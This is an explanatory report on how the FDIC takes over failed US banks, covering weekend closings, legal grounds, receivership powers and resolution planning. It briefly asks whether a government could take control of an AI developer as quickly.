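# FDIC weekend bank closures, and whether an AI developer could be taken over as fast

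## How a failed bank is taken over, and why on a Friday

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) is the US agency that insures bank deposits and takes over insured banks that fail. It carries out most takeovers over a weekend. Metropolitan Capital Bank & Trust, a Chicago bank with a single office, is an ordinary case. It closed on Friday, January 30, 2026, and the FDIC took control with a buyer already signed up. The FDIC (2026) told customers they could write checks and use their cards over the weekend, and the office would reopen on Monday, February 2, as a branch of First Independence Bank. Depositors automatically became customers of First Independence.

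### Why a bank can fail quickly

A bank borrows from its depositors and lends the money out. The loans may run for thirty years, while most depositors can ask for their money back today. This ordinarily works because few depositors withdraw on any one day, so the bank needs to keep only a small part of its deposits in cash. In a run, many depositors try to withdraw at once. Each has a reason to hurry, because the bank pays the early ones in full and may run out of cash before the late ones are paid. Even a depositor who thinks the bank is sound may do well to withdraw if others are withdrawing. Customers of Washington Mutual, a Seattle bank with $307 billion in assets, withdrew nearly $17 billion in the ten days before regulators seized it in September 2008, according to American Banker's *Failures That Couldn't Wait for Friday*. Washington Mutual's failure is still the largest bank failure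 in US history.

Deposit insurance removes most of the reason for depositors to rush to withdraw their money. Congress created the FDIC in 1933, after more than 9,000 financial institutions had suspended operations in about four years, according to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*. The agency now generally covers up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per ownership category (a joint account counts separately from a personal one). It pays from the Deposit Insurance Fund, which it fills mainly with quarterly premiums from banks.

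Money above the limit is an uninsured deposit, and its owner can lose part of it. When a bank in LaGrange, Georgia, failed on May 1, 2026, the buyer took on substantially all of the insured deposits (law firm Orrick, *FDIC oversees deposit transfer after Georgia regulator takes possession of state-chartered bank*, 2026). Any further payment to the other depositors would depend on what the FDIC recovered from the bank's remaining assets (American Banker, *Georgia lender's demise marks second bank fails this year*, 2026). Large depositors therefore still have reason to run. EconoFact noted that Signature Bank, which failed during a run in March 2023, had a large share of deposits above the limit.

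A bank can fail because it is insolvent, meaning its assets are worth less than it owes, or because it is illiquid, meaning it cannot pay what people are asking for today, whatever its assets are worth. A bank with $10 million in cash, $90 million in loans and $92 million in deposits has $8 million in capital, which is the owners' stake. If $9 million of the loans go bad, the bank is insolvent, though it may go on meeting withdrawals for months. If every loan is good but depositors ask for $30 million in one afternoon, the bank is illiquid and must find another $20 million. If buyers will pay only 70 cents on the dollar at such short notice, it has to sell about $28.6 million of loans to raise that sum. The loss of about $8.6 million wipes out its capital and makes it insolvent too.

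When a bank's capital runs down, the FDIC handbook allows 90 days or less from the first notice of a likely failure to the closing, because regulators must generally close a bank within 90 days of its tangible equity falling to 2 percent of assets. When a bank runs short of cash, regulators have far less time.

Real failures do not always fit a single category. *United Fidelity Bank Collapse* (Cameron, 2026) reports that a federal regulator closed United Fidelity Bank of Evansville, Indiana, on November 27, 2026, after judging that the bank would probably be unable to meet its depositors' demands, which is a finding of illiquidity. But the FDIC expects the failure to cost its fund $1.83 billion, and the bank had about $5.9 billion in assets on its books eight weeks earlier, according to *United Fidelity Bank seized in biggest US bank failure since 2024* (Associated Press, 2026). A shortage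 of cash alone would hardly explain a loss of that size.

### Receivers, conservators and resolution

The state or federal agency that licensed the bank normally closes it and appoints the FDIC as receiver. A receiver takes over a failed company's property, sells it or winds it down, and pays the creditors. The law gives the FDIC unusually strong powers to do this. A conservator takes control of a troubled company to keep it running and preserve it. "Custodian" here means either one, or anyone else who takes control of a company under legal authority.

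"Resolution" has a less settled meaning. *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the 2008–2013 banking crisis, uses it only for the opening phase of a receivership, but notes that people also use it for the entire receivership. A still wider sense, which covers the whole process of dealing with a failing bank from first planning to final sale or liquidation, is more useful for asking how long a takeover takes.

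According to the same history, on the day of the closure the chartering authority (the agency that licensed the bank) revokes the charter, closes the bank and appoints the FDIC as receiver of the entire bank. If the FDIC has found a buyer in advance, it immediately transfers the assets and deposits that the buyer has agreed to take, so deposits can go from the old bank to the FDIC and on to the new bank in a single evening.

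### What Friday evening offers

The simplest advantage of a Friday closing is time. *Freaky Friday* (2023), a newsletter from the weeks after the large California lender Silicon Valley Bank failed, cites an FDIC spokesman who said that shutting a bank at the close of business on Friday gave the agency 60 hours to prepare it for reopening. A Tuesday evening closing would leave about 16 hours.

The FDIC also needs a fixed time to measure each account, because the insurance limit applies to what a depositor had on the day of failure. Suppose a customer holds $260,000 and orders a payment of $15,000 that afternoon. If the payment counts as that day's business, the balance is $245,000 and fully insured; otherwise, $10,000 is over the limit. Banks use cutoff times to decide which day a transaction belongs to, and these differ for checks, wire transfers, cash machines and tellers. Most banks also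 post at least some of the day's transactions in a batch that night or early the next morning.

Under the FDIC's *Processing of Deposit Accounts in the Event of an Insured Depository Institution* (2009), the agency uses the ledger balance at the end of the day. It usually keeps the failed bank's own cutoff times, but it can impose an earlier cutoff when it acts to stop money moving in or out. The FDIC explained in the rule that it had usually taken over after a bank closed on a Friday, when a bank with a few branches in one state had completed the day's transactions and its balances were fairly easy to establish. Interstate branches, and accounts that automatically sweep money into investments, had since made this work much more complicated, so a Friday close gives a less clean stopping point at a large bank.

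Closing on a Friday also helps because the main US systems for large transfers between banks have long settled only on business days, so fewer new payments arrive while staff reconcile the old ones. The weekend pause is less complete than it was, since instant-payment services now run at all hours and some branches open on Saturdays.

United Fidelity had branches of that kind. The FDIC arranged for them to reopen under the name of the buyer, First Citizens, the morning after the closing, and for the rest to reopen on Monday, according to the announcement reprinted in The Highland County Press' *Indiana based United Fidelity Bank assets assumed by First-Citizens Bank*. In the meantime, customers could write checks and use cash machines and debit cards. The main service they lost was the teller's window, during hours when few would have used it.

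The FDIC tries to reopen banks quickly because a closed bank frightens people. The journalist Colin Barr (2010) observed in *Bank failures take a breather* that the agency tends to avoid holiday weekends, when a bank would reopen a day late. United Fidelity closed on the day after Thanksgiving, but the following Monday was an ordinary business day.

Closing banks on a Friday is a custom, and no legal rule requires it. In March 2010 regulators closed LibertyPointe Bank in New York on a Thursday, because its staff and customers were largely Orthodox Jews and a Friday evening closing would have continued into the Sabbath. An FDIC spokesman said at the time, in American Banker's *Bank Failure Timed to Avoid Conflict*, that four of the nearly 200 banks that had failed since 2007 had closed on a day other than Friday. That figure looks too low, because the newspaper's later list of exceptions includes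 seven banks that closed on Thursday, July 2, 2009, ahead of Independence Day, and three that closed on earlier Thursdays, including Washington Mutual. The spokesman was probably counting dates rather than banks. Even with ten exceptions, about 95 percent of the closings were on a Friday.

Some exceptions to Friday closings are due to holidays or religious observance, and others to emergencies. Washington Mutual and Miami Valley Bank, a small Ohio lender, were losing deposits. First National Bank of Keystone, in West Virginia, closed on a Wednesday in September 1999 after fraud, with half its assets missing. The FDIC was issuing checks to depositors by the following Tuesday. The owner of Central Arizona Bank went to court to prevent its seizure and won a three-day delay, which moved the closing to a Tuesday. Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday, but regulators had to step in in the middle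 of the day, a speaker at Brookings (2024) recalled.

### How often it happens

The number of bank failures varies widely from year to year. Three banks failed in 2007, 25 in 2008 and 140 in 2009, according to RTTNews (2010). Failures peaked in 2010 at 157, or about three a week, which *How the FDIC takes over a failed bank* (Roberts, 2011) noted was the most in almost 20 years. Barr reported that one Friday in August 2010 was the first without a failure since the July 4 weekend. The count fell to 92 in 2011, and KBRA's *Loan Quality, Consent Order Were Key Factors Behind the Second Bank Failure* (2026) gives 51 for 2012 and 24 for 2013.

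Five banks failed in 2023, including Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. Two failed in 2024 and two in 2025. The seven that had failed in 2026 by November 27 all closed on Fridays. Seven is the most in a year since 2017, when there were eight, according to EconoTimes' *Seven U.S. Banks Had Failed by Nov. 27, Highest Since 2017* (2026).

A count of failures is a poor guide to the money involved. Kentland Federal Savings and Loan, which failed in July 2026 with $3.7 million in assets, was the smallest standalone bank in the country (Sanneh 2026, *Smallest standalone bank in America fails*). United Fidelity was about 1,600 times as large. The year's other six failed banks together held around $1.4 billion, according to Cameron, roughly a quarter of United Fidelity's assets.

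Long before the recent cases, the FDIC managed more than 1,600 bank failures in the crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, according to its own history. Probably few other public bodies have carried out one kind of corporate takeover so many times.

### The same question for an AI developer

No government has this kind of practice with AI developers, the companies that train and run the most capable AI models. In a training run, which can last weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips, software adjusts a vast set of numbers until the model performs well. The file of final numbers, called the model weights, makes up the trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. Those computers stand in data centers, large buildings with heavy supplies of power and cooling, which the developer may own or rent. If a government had legal grounds to take control of such a company,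 could it do so as quickly and as quietly as the FDIC takes a bank? Deposits are entries in a ledger, which the FDIC can freeze on Friday and correct on Saturday, but taking control of a developer would not remove copies of the weights that someone had already made.

The speed of a takeover can be measured over three periods. The first is the time from warning to legal control, which is up to about 90 days for a bank short of capital but can be a single day in a run. Sometimes the failing bank finds a way to survive, and the planned closing never happens.

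Another period runs from the legal order until the custodian has practical control, meaning that its own people decide what moves in and out. At a bank this takes hours, or at most the weekend, and it is the part the public sees.

The last interval, from practical control to a finished sale or wind-down, is easy to overlook because the new sign over the door makes the takeover look complete. First Citizens had agreed to buy United Fidelity by the time of the closing, but it postponed the full conversion to its own systems. The receivership continues, often for years, until the FDIC has disposed of every remaining asset and dealt with every claim. For an AI developer, the relative lengths of these intervals could differ. A court might grant control overnight to a custodian who has nobody able to run the systems, or spend months on an order that a few engineers could carry out in an hour.

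## Who can close a bank and what the receiver gains at once

A US bank regulator can take a bank from its owners with a signed order, without a judge's prior approval. For a national bank, which has a federal charter, the order comes from the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the federal agency that licenses such banks. Under the U.S. Code's *Appointment of receiver for a national bank*, the Comptroller may appoint a receiver "without prior notice or hearings", and the receiver of an insured bank must be the FDIC. A state banking authority closes the banks it chartered and offers the appointment to the FDIC. The FDIC may decline, but according to its *Resolutions Handbook* (2019), an earlier edition of the current handbook, most states now require its appointment and exceptions are rare.

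Closing the bank and appointing the FDIC as receiver are a single act, so the old management loses its authority at the moment the FDIC gains it. That leaves no legal gap in which someone could move money out.

Before the FDIC took on this job in 1933, experienced receivers were scarce, and there were concerns that officials gave the work to political friends, who dragged it out to earn larger commissions. According to the FDIC, a federal liquidation took about six years on average. Depositors at federally chartered banks that failed between 1921 and 1930 got back an average of 58 percent of their money. Congress preferred a receiver with a stake in the result. The FDIC has one because it takes over insured depositors' claims against the bank when it pays them, which usually makes it the largest creditor.

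### The grounds for closing a bank

The regulator does need a legal ground. Section 1821(c)(5) of title 12, in the U.S. Code's *Insurance Funds*, lists thirteen, several of them financial, and any one is enough. A regulator can close a bank if its assets are worth less than its obligations, if its capital has fallen to a critical level, or if it is likely to be unable to meet its depositors' demands in the normal course of business. The last of these was the finding against United Fidelity. Because the inability to pay need only be "likely", the regulator can act before the bank turns a depositor away.

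Other grounds concern conduct and can apply to a solvent bank. They include hiding records or assets from an examiner, willfully violating a final cease-and-desist order, and losing a substantial part of the bank's assets through unlawful or unsafe practices. The loosest ground is an "unsafe or unsound condition to transact business", which leaves much to the regulator's judgment.

The bank can also consent to the appointment by a resolution of its board or its shareholders. Subsection (c)(12) protects directors who consent in good faith from suits by shareholders and creditors. Without that protection, directors might fight a closing they knew was unavoidable because they feared being sued for consenting.

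### The 90-day rule

A bank is "critically undercapitalized" when its tangible equity falls to 2 percent of its assets, and its federal regulator must then appoint a receiver or, if the FDIC agrees, a conservator within 90 days (12 U.S.C. § 1831o(h)(3)). Tangible equity excludes assets such as goodwill that a receiver would struggle to sell.

If the bank in the earlier example, with $100 million in assets and $92 million in deposits, loses $6.2 million on bad loans, it has $93.8 million in assets and $1.8 million in equity, or about 1.9 percent of assets. On paper it can still pay everyone, but the 90 days have begun. Congress wanted regulators to resolve failing banks with the least long-term loss to the insurance fund, and a threshold above zero helps because a failing bank's loans often turn out to be worth less than its books show.

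The regulator can depart from this deadline if the FDIC agrees and the regulator records why a different course would work better, but it must renew the decision every 90 days. It must appoint a receiver if the bank's capital is still at the critical level on average during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after the bank first became critically undercapitalized. To avoid this, the bank must have positive net worth, comply with an approved plan to rebuild its capital, show sustainable profits or improving earnings, and be reducing its share of bad loans. The heads of the regulator and the FDIC must also both certify that the bank is viable.

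The bank's directors usually know about the problem well before the 90 days start. A bank that drops below the ordinary capital minimum, which is higher than the level that starts the 90 days, generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the regulator generally has 60 days to respond. If the plan fails, the regulator can order the bank to sell new shares or dismiss directors. These steps often give the board months of formal warnings before it loses the bank, though a sudden large loss can take a bank straight past them.

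### When the FDIC appoints itself

A chartering authority that waits too long to close a bank does not bear the losses from the delay. If the bank keeps losing money, much of the extra loss falls on the FDIC's insurance fund. According to the FDIC, Congress worried that the FDIC depended on other agencies' judgment, and in 1991 gave it the power to appoint itself receiver.

Under section 1821(c)(10), the FDIC's board must find that one of the thirteen grounds exists and that the appointment is necessary to reduce a loss to the fund or the risk of one. It must consult the bank's federal regulator and any state supervisor, but does not need their consent. The 2019 handbook describes this as a power over state-chartered banks, but the wording of subsection (c)(10) covers any insured bank.

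Two narrower routes apply to state banks. Subsection (c)(9) allows a bank's federal regulator to appoint the FDIC when the bank is short of capital. Subsection (c)(4) allows the FDIC to take over a bank after a state has closed it, or after another custodian has held it for at least 15 days in a row and a depositor still cannot withdraw insured money. A state therefore cannot keep a failing bank open by declining to act.

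### What the receiver takes over

On appointment, the FDIC succeeds "by operation of law" to the rights and powers of the bank, and to those of its shareholders, directors and officers with respect to the bank (subsection (d)(2)(A)). Nobody at the bank has to vote or sign anything. The FDIC can immediately do what the board could have done, such as selling a loan or dismissing an executive, and what would normally take a shareholder vote, such as merging the bank into another. The directors no longer have any authority. The shareholders still own their shares, but the shares are now only a claim on whatever remains after everyone else has been paid.

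In an ordinary sale of a company, the buyer negotiates with the board, the shareholders may have to vote, and landlords and lenders often have a right to approve the new owner. Any of them can hold out for more time or money. Under subsection (d)(2)(G), the FDIC can transfer any of the bank's assets and liabilities without consent from any of these parties, which saves a great deal of time. It needs approval from the receiving bank's federal regulator, unless that bank is a bridge bank, a temporary bank that the FDIC controls.

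These powers are unusual compared with those of a bankruptcy trustee, although an insured bank cannot file for bankruptcy. A trustee also takes charge of a failed company's property, but works under a court and normally needs its permission to sell the business, which gives creditors a chance to object. No court supervises the FDIC as receiver, and no other federal or state agency can direct its work.

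A conservator has many of the same powers as a receiver, but the bank stays under its regulator's supervision. The FDIC says it has served as conservator only twice. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which Congress has since abolished, appointed it both times.

### Keeping the bank's contracts in place

A receiver with full legal control on Friday could still lose the business by Monday if suppliers, landlords and lenders canceled their contracts. Many commercial contracts let one party cancel if the other becomes insolvent. Subsection (e)(13) lets the FDIC enforce a contract despite such a clause, and bankruptcy law also blocks most such clauses. For 90 days after a receiver's appointment, or 45 days after a conservator's, the other party also needs the FDIC's consent to cancel for any other reason, such as a missed payment, or to seize the bank's property.

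If a company runs a failed bank's account software and is owed two months' fees, it cannot cancel the contract on the ground that the bank is in receivership, and for 90 days it cannot cancel over the unpaid bill. It has to file a claim for the old fees and may recover little of them. But under subsection (e)(7), the FDIC must pay the contract price for any service it accepts after its appointment. That payment is an expense of the receivership and ranks ahead of even the depositors' claims, so the company has good reason to keep the software running.

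Swaps, repurchase agreements and similar financial contracts follow different rules, which the FDIC considers necessary to protect the stability of financial markets. The other party to one of these "qualified financial contracts" cannot terminate it because of the receivership until 5 p.m. Eastern time on the next business day (subsection (e)(10)). This normally gives the FDIC until Monday afternoon after a Friday closing, but only until Wednesday afternoon after a Tuesday closing. If the FDIC transfers the contracts to a sound institution and gives notice in time, the other party can no longer terminate because of the receivership. The FDIC must transfer all of its contracts with that party or none, so it cannot transfer only the profitable ones. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the other party can generally terminate at once.

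Subsection (e)(1) also allows the FDIC to repudiate any contract or lease that it judges burdensome, if doing so would help it wind up the bank's affairs in an orderly way. It must decide within a reasonable time, typically 180 days. The other party can claim its direct losses, but not lost profits or punitive damages. If the bank has eight years left on an office lease and the FDIC repudiates it after four months, the landlord can claim rent up to that point but not for the remaining years.

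A bankruptcy trustee can reject only "executory" contracts, broadly those under which both sides still have something to do. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a contract generally counts as rejected unless the trustee gets a court order within 60 days to keep it, whereas in an FDIC receivership it stays in force until the FDIC repudiates it. The FDIC rule suits a weekend takeover because the FDIC doesn't have to read every contract before Monday.

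### Lawsuits and claims

A bankruptcy filing gives stronger immediate protection from lawsuits than an FDIC takeover does. It halts them automatically until the court lifts the stay or the case ends. The FDIC has to ask for a stay. Subsection (d)(12) requires the court to grant it, but it can last no more than 90 days for a receiver or 45 for a conservator.

The FDIC has other protections that matter more in the long run. Under subsection (j), courts generally may not restrain the FDIC from using its powers as receiver. People with claims against the bank must also file them with the FDIC before going to court. They have at least 90 days to file after the FDIC publishes its notice, and the FDIC then has 180 days to decide. Anyone it turns down can sue within 60 days. In bankruptcy, by contrast, a judge decides any claim the trustee objects to.

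The FDIC is also not bound by agreements that aren't properly documented in the bank's records, which makes it safer to sell a bank quickly. For example, a borrower who owes $2 million cannot avoid repaying half by claiming that a former loan officer privately promised to forgive it. The FDIC and the buyer can therefore value the loan from the file, without first interviewing everyone who might have made a side deal. The FDIC can also reverse certain deliberately fraudulent transfers made up to five years before its appointment. The limit under federal bankruptcy law is two years, though state law sometimes gives a bankruptcy trustee longer.

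### A hearing only after the seizure

One objection is that the government takes the owners' property before hearing from them. A national bank has 30 days to ask a federal court to remove the receiver. Subsection (c)(7) gives the same right to a bank when the FDIC appoints itself receiver, or when a federal regulator appoints the FDIC as receiver of a state bank that is short of capital. By the time a judge rules, another bank may have been serving the customers for months. It is hard to see how a court could then restore the old bank, even if the owners won.

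It can also be unclear who may act for the bank in court, since the right to sue belongs to the bank and the FDIC now holds the bank's powers. The same problem arose in *Home Loan Bank Board v. Mallonee*, a later appeal in the dispute that produced the leading case. A shareholder had named his own savings association as a defendant, arguing that it could not defend itself while a conservator controlled it.

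That leading case is the Supreme Court's *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947). On May 20, 1946, federal officials appointed a conservator for the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association in California without notice or a hearing, and he took possession at once. The officials accused the association's managers of falsifying records and using the association for personal gain. One director had allegedly removed a $50,000 cashier's check during an examination. Shareholders sued, and a three-judge court, without holding a trial, struck down the law that authorized the seizure. It ordered the conservator out and barred the officials from holding the hearing that the association had requested.

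The Supreme Court reversed. Most of the opinion concerns whether Congress had given the officials too much freedom to write their own rules, and only a few sentences address the timing of the hearing. The Court called seizure before a hearing "a drastic procedure", but found it constitutional in light of the history and customs of banking, because a bank could not keep its credit during an investigation. News of a hearing could start a run, and the bank might fail before the hearing was over.

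The Court added that the association had accepted a charter under the same law, so it could not keep the law's benefits while attacking one of its main conditions. The Court left open a possible remedy if officials "maliciously, wantonly, and without cause" destroyed a bank's credit.

The ruling applies well beyond insolvent banks. The trial court, in *Mallonee v. Fahey*, had described the association as "entirely solvent", with about $26 million in assets and $1.3 million in reserves and undivided profits. No court had tested the charges against its managers either. The shareholders had blocked the hearing at which the officials would have tried to prove those charges, so the U.S. Supreme Court assumed for the purposes of its decision that the officials could prove them.

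A closed hearing before a judge would avoid alerting depositors, but it would work better for a bank that is slowly running out of capital than for one in the middle of a run, where a few days' delay could be fatal. It would also warn managers who were hiding records. Owners who learn of a closing in advance can already try to stop the chartering authority in court, as the owner of Central Arizona Bank did for three days. Subsection (j) protects the FDIC only once it has become conservator or receiver.

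### What the owners have lost

Shareholders of an insolvent bank usually have little to be compensated for, because the bank's losses have already used up their stake. Subsection (d)(11) sets the order of payment. The receiver's expenses come first, then deposits, general creditors and subordinated creditors (lenders who agreed to be paid after the other creditors). Shareholders come last, and each group must be paid in full before the next receives anything. Bankruptcy law also puts shareholders last, but it gives deposits no special place among unsecured debts.

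If the example bank loses $9 million on its loans, it has $91 million in assets and still owes its depositors $92 million. If the receivership costs $2 million to run, $89 million is left for the depositors, about 97 cents on the dollar. The shareholders would get nothing until the receiver recovered another $3 million for the depositors.

Shares in a failing bank may still trade above zero. If the bank stays open and its loans recover, the shareholders gain, but if things get worse, depositors and the insurance fund bear the extra losses. Shareholders may feel a real loss when closure takes away the chance of recovery, but that chance got its value from risk that depositors and the fund were carrying.

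A solvent bank is a harder case. Suppose the same bank has made only good loans and fails because of a run, with its owners' $8 million stake intact on the day it closes. If the receiver sells the $90 million in loans for 95 cents on the dollar and spends $2 million on the work, $1.5 million remains for the shareholders. At 93 cents they get nothing. They can fairly argue that a more patient seller would have got the full price, but subsection (i)(2) limits any claimant to what a liquidation would have paid. The owners of a healthy company, such as an AI developer, would have much more to lose if it were seized for a reason other than insolvency.

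## Preparing the takeover while the bank is still open

While a failing bank is still open, the FDIC normally finds out what its loans are worth, which company runs its account software and who might want to buy its branches. The bank's directors know this is happening. Without this information, the FDIC would struggle to reopen the bank on Monday, even if it gained all these powers on Friday evening.

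### The 90 days before a capital failure

The FDIC starts preparing when the chartering authority warns it that a bank may fail. In a capital failure, the bank usually closes within 90 days of that warning. According to the FDIC's handbook, bids should ideally arrive one to two weeks before the closing. That leaves the FDIC at most 83 days to study the bank, value its assets and let bidders examine it.

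The FDIC typically begins by sending one or more people to the bank. They study its finances and operations and start to prepare a sealed-bid auction. They also meet the board of directors, explain how a resolution works and ask the board to formally allow bidders approved by the regulators to inspect the bank on site if necessary.

The FDIC needs the board's agreement because, until the closing, the directors decide who may enter the bank and examine its files. A board that refused could not prevent the closing, but bidders would probably offer less because they had less information about the bank.

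For several weeks, the directors may still be trying to keep the bank open by raising capital or finding a buyer, while the FDIC looks for a buyer to take over after the bank fails. If the directors succeed, the FDIC consults the regulators and stops its own work.

The FDIC uses the bank's records to decide what kinds of deal to offer. It considers how much time is left, how attractive the deposits would be to other banks in the area, and whether there are signs of fraud or serious computer problems. It generally offers bidders several options, because that tends to bring in more bids.

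### Putting a value on the assets

The FDIC has to compare every bid with the cost of liquidating the bank, so it needs its own estimate of what the assets are worth. It usually hires outside specialists to make the estimate. Reading every loan file would take too long, so they sort the assets into groups, such as home loans and commercial property loans, examine a sample from each group and apply the results to the rest.

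The specialists estimate what the assets would sell for in the current market, and how much the FDIC would lose if it held them to maturity and collected as much as it could. Suppose a bank has $400 million in commercial property loans and the specialists examine $40 million of them. They judge that buyers would pay $34 million for the sample today, but that an owner who held the loans to maturity could collect $37 million. At the same loss rates, the estimated loss on the whole group is $60 million from an immediate sale or $30 million from holding the loans.

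The second figure is smaller, but the money would come in over years. Sampling also magnifies mistakes. If the specialists overvalue the sample by $1 million, their estimate for the whole group is $10 million too high.

### The virtual data room

Bidders do much of their research in a virtual data room, a secure website where the FDIC posts the bank's financial and operating records, draft legal documents and the bidding rules. They must sign a confidentiality agreement first. The FDIC removes customers' personal details, gives every bidder the same information and sends an alert when it adds something new. Bidders can use the site at any hour, which helps when they have only a few weeks.

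A better data room can lead to higher bids. Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman, said in a 2025 speech, *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures*, that nearly all possible buyers had told the agency they wanted complete, well-organized and timely information. They also asked for internal risk reports and up-to-date figures on the bank's cash position, which a bank can easily supply.

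A bidder who cannot check whether a group of loans is sound bids less to allow for the chance that it is not. Hill called this discount an "uncertainty premium", which the insurance fund pays.

### When the bank is running out of cash

A bank that is losing deposits may not survive long enough for all this work. The FDIC's example timeline for such a failure is much shorter. It still includes a data room, invitations to bidders, time for their research and a decision on the bids, but it leaves out the board's resolution and the asset valuation, which are separate steps in the timeline for a capital failure. The FDIC still has to estimate what liquidation would cost, so it presumably relies on rougher figures.

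Sometimes the FDIC has too little time to scan the loan files for the data room, but enough to bring several bidders to the bank to read them on paper. The bidders may also get to question one or more senior executives. These visits save the FDIC some preparation but make the plan harder to hide from employees.

Less time for research can also mean fewer bids. Possible buyers told the FDIC that a very short deadline made it much harder to bid, according to Hill. A bank with two days to review a large portfolio of property loans may bid only for the deposits.

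### The closing plan and the people who carry it out

The FDIC has to plan the closing as well as the sale, so it writes a strategic resolution plan that sets out how it intends to deal with that bank and what the closing will require. Two people lead the work. The receiver-in-charge acts for the FDIC as receiver and has overall responsibility for the failed bank, and the closing manager organizes the closing team and its work over the weekend.

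The size of the team depends mainly on the bank's assets, the number of branches and the type of transaction. A bank with more assets usually has more loans and accounts to check. The FDIC also has to take control of every branch on Friday evening, so a bank with thirty small branches may need a larger team than a bank with the same assets and a single office.

The FDIC needs more of its own staff if it has to pay depositors itself than if a buyer takes over the deposits and branches, because a buyer's employees can help serve customers on Monday. It may not know which will happen until the bids arrive, so it has to plan for more than one outcome. Once it has chosen a buyer, it has the buyer sign the contract before the bank closes, and meets with the buyer and the chartering authority to plan the logistics.

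One very large failure, or many small ones close together, could require more people than the FDIC's resolution divisions have. Hill says the agency has started training employees from other divisions as a reserve.

### Planning for banks above $100 billion

For a very large bank, 90 days is a short time to prepare from scratch, because its operations are more complicated and fewer buyers are big enough to take it on. Before the failures of 2023, the FDIC's planning timeline for banks with at least $100 billion in assets began about 18 months before failure. The phases below come from *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024), a report by the FDIC's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog. Their lengths are representative, and the FDIC expected them to vary from case to case.

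| Phase | Days before failure | The FDIC's main work |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | 540 to 270 | Decide what information it needs, update its plans for the bank and assess how a resolution might go |
| Heightened monitoring | 270 to 90 | Begin detailed planning for the resolution, the receivership and the sale |
| Runway | 90 to 0 | Prepare documents for a bridge bank, compare the costs of the options and get the receivership ready to operate |

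The FDIC does some planning even when a bank looks healthy. In 2019 it created a division for large and complex institutions, which monitors these banks even when another agency is their main regulator. The division's planning documents for individual banks cover the possible ways to resolve each one and the services that would have to continue after it failed.

There is also a general framework for large failures. In early 2023 it listed 63 main actions and decisions and divided the work into 14 areas, including valuation, claims, public communications and the transfer of the bank's employees.

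The timeline fits a bank that weakens slowly. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature had each been in the watch phase for almost a year when the FDIC learned that they might fail. The FDIC then had one day to prepare for Silicon Valley Bank's failure and two days for Signature's, according to its Office of Inspector General. Neither bank went through heightened monitoring, the phase in which the FDIC would have started detailed work on the closing and the sale.

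### The plans that large banks file

The FDIC also gets information from plans that large banks must write for their own failure. The largest banking groups file "living wills" with the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A living will covers the whole group, including businesses that are not banks, and describes how the group could go through ordinary bankruptcy without endangering the financial system. In September 2026 the two agencies published comments on the latest plans, filed the previous October, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for 15 banking organizations* (2026).

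Insured banks also file separate plans with the FDIC. These cover only the bank, assume that the FDIC will take it over and describe its operations in more detail, so they are more useful for a weekend closing. The FDIC's current rule, *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions With $100 Billion or More* (2024), requires full plans from banks with at least $100 billion in assets and more limited information from those with between $50 billion and $100 billion.

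Under the 2024 rule, a bank had to choose a strategy for its resolution and build its plan around that strategy. The rule strongly favored a bridge bank. The bank also had to analyze how it might fail, and the FDIC would judge whether the plan was credible.

### The shift toward a weekend sale

In April 2025 the FDIC waived several of these requirements for the plans due that July. Banks no longer had to base their plans on a bridge bank or write at length about hypothetical failures, and the FDIC stopped applying the credibility standard. It still expected banks to show that they could set up a data room quickly.

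Hill argued that bridge banks had proved costly in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature kept losing deposits and value after the FDIC put them into bridge banks. He therefore wanted the plans to make a weekend sale as likely as possible. If no buyer was ready in time, he wanted the FDIC to be able to run the bank briefly while it looked for one. Hill had earlier told a bankers' conference that the 2024 rule took the "wrong lessons" from the 2023 failures, according to American Banker's *FDIC's Travis Hill previews new resolution standards*.

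The FDIC probably also wanted to save banks work. The lawyers Wellman, Bloomfield and Stoker (2025), in *Key Aspects Of FDIC's Resolution Planning FAQ*, connected the changes to a broader effort to reduce the burden of bank regulation.

The case for dropping the hypothetical scenarios is fairly strong, because a bank is unlikely to predict how it will fail, while a good description of its computer systems is useful whatever the cause. But practical information also goes out of date. Hill gave the example of a list of key employees. The FDIC needs to know whom to talk to when a bank fails, so the bank's ability to produce a correct list that day is more useful than a list from an old plan.

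At the end of 2025 the FDIC said that it would propose making the waivers permanent, according to regreport.info's *Resolution planning requirements eased in 2025 will be proposed as permanent* (2025). The proposal came on June 25, 2026, and went further than the waivers. The FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Amend the Rule Requiring Resolution Submissions* (2026) would make these changes:

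- Only banks with at least $100 billion in assets would have to file. KPMG (2026) put the number of banks at 32, down from 48.
- They would file every three years and report major changes in between.
- More than half of the required content would go, including the analysis of strategies and hypothetical failures.
- Banks would still describe their finances, corporate structure, key staff and information systems. They would add a map of how their computer systems fit together, and more detail on their deposit business and their qualified financial contracts, such as swaps.

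Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) described the proposal as a shift from resolution strategy to the operational information the FDIC would need if a bank failed.

The proposal would also end the FDIC's power under this rule to test what banks can do. This is surprising because eight months earlier Hill had said the FDIC would look for ways to rely more on such tests and less on written plans. A separate proposal would partly replace the tests with a financial incentive. Large banks could pay lower insurance premiums if they passed a data room test or gave the FDIC access to specified data (FDIC, 2026).

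But a discount may not persuade the banks that most need testing. A bank with disorganized records would have to spend more to qualify, and might decide the saving was not worth it. The FDIC would then know least about the data of a bank whose failure would be especially hard to manage.

Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency and a member of the FDIC's board, wants to go further. In a statement published by his agency, the OCC (2026), he called resolution planning a "compliance exercise" and said the FDIC should spend its resources on rebuilding its ability to carry out resolutions. Planning is hard to separate completely from that ability, since even an experienced closing team needs to know which systems keep payments moving.

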